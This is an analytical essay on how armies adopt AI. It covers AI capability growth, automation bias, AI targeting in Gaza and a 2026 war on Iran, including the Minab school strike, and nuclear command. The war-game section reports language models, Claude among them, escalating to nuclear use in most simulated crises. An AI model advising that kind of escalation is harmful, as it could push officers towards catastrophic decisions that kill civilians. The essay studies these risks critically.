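Electricity took about four decades to transform factories, and a similar delay would put the full military effect of AI around the 2050s. The strongest reason to doubt this is how fast AI is improving. On 20 November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and METR finds that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

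A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold over the 24 months allowed for Replicator. The electric motor never improved at a comparable rate. With growth this fast, a plan for military AI can be out of date well before anyone has carried it out.

AI can improve quickly while armies adopt it slowly, because a better model speeds up only part of the work. Armies still have to train mechanics and persuade generals. Suppose an army needs 24 months to adopt a system, including six to write the software. If AI makes writing the software ten times faster, that step takes about 18 days, but adoption still takes more than 18 months. Rapid improvement can even cause delay, as it did with tanks in 1918, when factories wanted a fixed design and the Tank Corps kept asking for changes. An army can replace software much more easily than a tank,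 but it has to test each new version and teach people where it fails.

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, where failing half the time may be tolerable because someone can check the result. Performance on them is weak evidence of whether a small drone can tell a soldier from a farmer through smoke. The most capable models need far more computing power than such a drone can carry, and a link to a distant data centre could be jammed.

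The other side's best evidence is Ukraine, which shortened the parts of the process that don't involve software. It cut testing from a year or more to two weeks, and front-line units overruled sceptical commanders. If an army at war can do that and also use AI to write code, plan training and sort supplies, both parts of the 24 months shrink.

Neither side's argument holds for every kind of military AI. In cyber operations, intelligence analysis and planning, AI seems likely to spread much faster than electricity did, because the work resembles METR's tasks and an army can install a new model on computers it already has. Autonomous drones still depend on batteries, factories, repair crews and trust, and after four years of war in Ukraine, drones still rely on human pilots. The slowest part is reorganising armies around AI, which may take about as long as factories took to reorganise around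 electricity by giving each machine its own motor.

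## Would armies use AI that they do not fully trust?

A commander can plan around a weapon that fails in a known way, for instance by not using a gun in winter if it jams in the cold. AI is harder to plan around, because it may work well for months and then fail when the light changes or the enemy paints its trucks differently. Some analysts therefore expect armies in a major war to use less AI than their leaders now promise.

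Armies have often used weapons before they were reliable. Whether an army kept using such a weapon depended on what alternatives it had and on who suffered when the weapon failed.

### The case for expecting caution

In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke argue that new technologies are often brittle at first. They think a few well-publicised accidents could slow or stop development, particularly of complicated systems such as swarms of drones that coordinate their own attacks.

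*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that hurried adoption could make soldiers less willing to rely on AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its forces to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out where a model fails. Kane and Chaudhry expect soldiers to distrust a tool whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and to work around it.

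Armed forces have sometimes held back technology they did not fully trust. In 2007 the US Army sent three small tracked robots with machine guns to Iraq. A soldier controlled each one remotely, but commanders worried about unintended movements, and the robots reportedly never fired at anyone. The warship captain who put off an AI update while fighting the Houthis in 2024 made a similar choice. But the soldiers could use ordinary machine guns instead, and the captain could keep the old software. Without such alternatives, distrust would be a weaker reason not to use a tool.

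### A torpedo and an air-defence system

The American navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that often failed. It had three faults, and each hid the next. It ran about eleven feet deeper than crews set it, so it often passed under the target. Its magnetic exploder, which should have gone off beneath a ship's keel, went off too early or not at all. And when a torpedo hit a ship squarely, the impact could jam the firing pin. The navy had tested an early version of the magnetic exploder against a real vessel only twice, in 1926, and it had failed once. Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each, so the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for them, was reluctant to destroy them in tests.

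Captains complained about their torpedoes from the first weeks of the war, and the bureau blamed their aim. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood's crews fired torpedoes through a fishing net in Western Australia, and the holes showed that they were running too deep. The bureau admitted that fault in August. Some crews secretly switched off the magnetic exploder, but Admiral Chester Nimitz did not order his submarines to do so until June 1943. A month later the *Tinosa* fired fifteen torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. Most hit but failed to explode, and the captain took his last one home for inspection. Lockwood's men then fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, found that the firing pin was too weak, and had a fix by the autumn.

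The navy thus relied on the Mark 14 for nearly two years before it worked properly. Most of its modern submarines had no good substitute, and a dud usually let a ship escape rather than getting Americans killed. The submarine crews knew that something was wrong because they could hear torpedoes hit without exploding. But an officer who approves a mistaken target from an AI system may get no such warning, because the weapon explodes where he expected it to.

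On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado returning to Kuwait for a missile homing in on its radar. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both men on the aircraft. A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments indicated that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the radar and hit a Patriot battery.

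Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at the army's troops, so the army kept its Patriots in place but put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire at once. On 2 April, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a battery detected what looked like an incoming missile, and an order went out to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, and it fired, shooting down an American navy jet and killing the pilot.

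The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the system had misidentified one flight in 10,000, it would have attacked about four friendly aircraft. The board said the army had trained crews to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control. The army tightened its rules when the system's mistakes began to kill allied pilots, but it has kept using the system.

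### Trusting a machine too much

The Patriot crews trusted their system too much. Psychologists call this automation bias. People with this bias follow automated advice even when better evidence contradicts it, or miss a problem because the machine did not report it. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those who had a computer aid that was usually right did worse than those with no aid, because they missed events the aid failed to report and followed its advice when instruments they knew to be accurate showed it was wrong.

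People can also trust a machine too little. In a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, people who saw a statistical model make forecasting mistakes were less willing to use it afterwards, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. This "algorithm aversion" is the best experimental support for the idea that distrust will limit military AI. But the same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. Requiring a person to approve each target might therefore make officers more comfortable relying on AI, whether or not the approval catches many mistakes.

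In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Many officers in a rapidly expanding army would probably be in the middle group, because they would have taken a short course but have little experience of the system failing.

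Professional experience may not correct this. In a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, national security professionals gave less weight to advice from an algorithm than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. None of these experiments tested people under fire, or late in a night of approving targets, when they might have less energy to disagree with a machine.

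### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel used AI on a large scale to find targets in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes both as drawing on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine now produced 100 a day.

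Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an article in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred names, judged the system to be right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to use its lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers also said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant.

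If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a two-step procedure in which analysts decided whether something qualified as a target and a more senior intelligence officer could then confirm the strike. The officers' account may be compatible with this, because both reviews could be quick. The dispute over what Lavender did is harder to resolve, since the army has not published its tests or the error rate of analysts who work without AI.

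An army may use a system like this even if it trusts its own analysts more. As an invented example, suppose its analysts can properly check 100 targets a day and get 5% of them wrong, while software with brief reviews produces 1,000 a day and gets 10% wrong. With the software, the army hits 900 correct targets a day instead of 95, and 100 wrong ones instead of five. A commander who counts correct hits will think the software is more than nine times as good. Most of the harm from the extra mistakes falls on civilians on the other side, and unlike the deaths of allied pilots in 2003, it gives the army little immediate reason to tighten its rules.

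### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned their strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry say this was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of these strikes.

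The armed forces had been using Maven's image-recognition software for eight years by then. They first took it to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, eight months after the Pentagon set up the project. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how the software was used in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. The software picked out a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm workers and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor said they were on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, though the list of strikes it assisted is still secret.

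Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that the American headquarters for the Middle East used Claude through Maven to generate and rank the first day's targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. President Trump had ordered the phasing out of Anthropic's products only the day before the war. The armed forces evidently preferred to keep using a model that their own government distrusted rather than change software in the first week of a war.

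#### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, beside a Revolutionary Guards base in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

It is fairly well established that the missile was American, although the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said "mistakes are made". In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission said American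 forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the site was a military target.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the Minab school, but it comes from leaks, since the Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November. The school and the base were once a single compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images showing that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An analyst noted the change in 2019, but the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab also reports that analysts could not update all their information before the strikes began.

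Nobody has shown that AI selected the school. The New York Times reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI or other software was to blame. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive part. O'Connor cites other reports of too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

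Even if AI did not choose the school, it may have passed on an old label as if it were current, or helped to produce so many targets that nobody had time to recheck them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. People also make such errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

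The armed forces kept using Maven after the deaths at Minab. Within a month the Pentagon had made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and funding. This is strong evidence that one terrible accident would not make an army give up AI during a war.

#### Thousands of targets without a victory

The pace of the strikes may have made mistakes more likely. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay published in Noema in August 2026, John Arquilla calculates that American forces hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which leaves just under three minutes to consider each. The actual time per target must have been longer, because many people work at once and planners had prepared some of the targets before the war. But targets approved long before the war are also the most likely to be out of date. Arquilla notes that the US Air Force eventually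 hopes to hit 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, is more interested in why the strikes did not bring victory. He argues that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war by itself, and that AI has not changed this. The United States flattened North Korean cities and got only a draw, and it lost in Vietnam despite dropping more bombs on the North than fell on Nazi Germany. The bombing of Iran also failed to make the government submit. By July Admiral Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November the government still held power, was still attacking American forces in the region, and had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers.

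The software may still have done its own job well. It found targets quickly, and one of the first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Rosen's warning about measuring the wrong thing in wartime fits this case. Arquilla himself expects AI to be very useful for maintenance, supply and supporting troops in battle. An army that agreed with him would move its AI to that work and might well use more AI.

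Disappointing results may not persuade an air force to change its methods. The British kept bombing Germany at night after their own photographs showed that most crews were missing their targets, and American officers are at least as committed to the idea that faster targeting wins wars as the British were to night bombing.

### War games played by language models

An army might be more hesitant to use an AI adviser that leaned towards nuclear war, as language models sometimes have in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first studies of this behaviour in 2024, and Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts the same year. Arquilla describes a more recent study by Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London.

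| Study | Players | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five language models | Eight invented countries, all run by the same model, over 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack | All five models escalated, and some used nuclear weapons |
| Lamparth and colleagues, 2024 | 214 national security experts, and models simulating such teams | A crisis between the United States and China | Broad agreement with the experts, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario |
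| Payne, 2026 | Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 | 21 simulated crises | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, strategic nuclear threats in 76% |

Payne's percentages correspond to 20 and 16 of the 21 games. Tactical weapons are smaller and meant for the battlefield, so these results don't mean that the models destroyed each other's cities in nearly every game.

People have behaved differently in similar games. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that the officials and officers who played American war games from 1958 to 1972 were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when they were losing. Arquilla thinks the models differ because they feel no moral abhorrence of nuclear war. Or they may treat the game as a story, because they were trained on many thrillers and nobody dies in a game, although nobody died in the games Pauly studied either. Results also depend on the instructions, the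 permitted actions and how the game describes victory, and newer models may behave differently.

The results matter more for staff officers who ask a language model for options than for letting a model run a war, which no government has announced plans to do. If the model tends to recommend escalation and officers tend to accept its advice, the two biases reinforce each other. The experiments on automation bias suggest that leaving the final decision to a human would only partly correct this.

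### Nuclear command

Armed forces have been most cautious about AI in nuclear command, and distrust is a large part of the reason. The navy could learn what was wrong with its torpedoes by firing more of them, but the first failure of an automated launch system might destroy the state that relied on it. There is also little experience to train such a system on, since only two atomic bombs have been used in war.

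False alarms gave officers another reason for caution. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov had doubts about the new system. If he had trusted it as the Patriot crews trusted theirs, he would have passed on a warning of nuclear attack.

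Speed also matters less in nuclear command than in air defence. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack, so it gains little by cutting a few minutes from the decision. This helps explain why the United States and China could agree in 2024 that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. States that fear a sudden attack, as the builders of Perimeter did, feel more pressure to speed up the decision.

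The caution applies mainly to the launch decision. Maas and colleagues argue that AI used in, around or against nuclear forces is more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous weapons are. For example, if software helped one country find a rival's missile submarines, the rival could fear losing them and put its forces on higher alert, even if the software had no role in launch decisions.

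Ordinary intelligence work can also create a crisis between nuclear powers. According to CNN, a false report produced with the help of AI nearly led American forces to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war on Iran (Schuler 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

Arquilla proposes that nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first and build this rule into any AI connected to their launch systems. He thinks compliance would be no harder to check than it is under the treaty banning chemical weapons. This seems too optimistic, because a government could easily change its software once inspectors had left. The rule also wouldn't prevent a launch based on a false warning, because a state that wrongly believed it was under nuclear attack would think it was retaliating.

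### Weaker enemies and equals

Israel and the United States used AI targeting against enemies that could do little to stop it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* that Iran had decided from the start not to contest the conventional fight because it knew it would lose. American forces could keep watching from aircraft and satellites and sending data to the computers that ran Maven.

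Even so, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days, hit several American radars and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). China could do much more damage. It reportedly already trains soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and attack its computing centres, and it could also jam or destroy satellites. Deception doesn't require advanced technology. In 1999 Serbian troops hid so well that, by Arquilla's account, 78 days of bombing did them negligible damage.

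Jamming and deception would make AI less reliable in a war between equals. But armies would also have more reason to use it, because they would have more targets to find, less time to find them, and heavier losses if they were late. Human analysts would be hampered too, so a commander would have to judge whether the software still did better than his staff could without it. Experience with the torpedo and the Patriot suggests that when this was unclear, armies would try the software first and restrict it later.

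In a war with China, mistakes would hurt the army itself more than they did in Gaza or Iran. If American software misidentified Chinese decoys as real targets, the United States would waste scarce long-range missiles that it can't quickly replace. A strike on the wrong site in China might hit a nuclear base. American commanders could ignore most of Iran's objections to a mistaken strike, but they would have to consider how China might respond to one. These risks would give officers strong reasons to check some targets very carefully, at least while they still had time.

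Gaza and Iran are less useful for predicting how people would use AI after the first weeks of a major war. Early on, each side would choose many of its targets from lists of fixed sites it had prepared in peacetime, when it had good images and working communications. Later the targets would move, communications would fail, and soldiers would learn which systems the enemy had fooled. They might stop using those systems long before their headquarters did, as some submarine crews did with the magnetic exploder, or go on approving bad targets because they could not see that the targets were bad.
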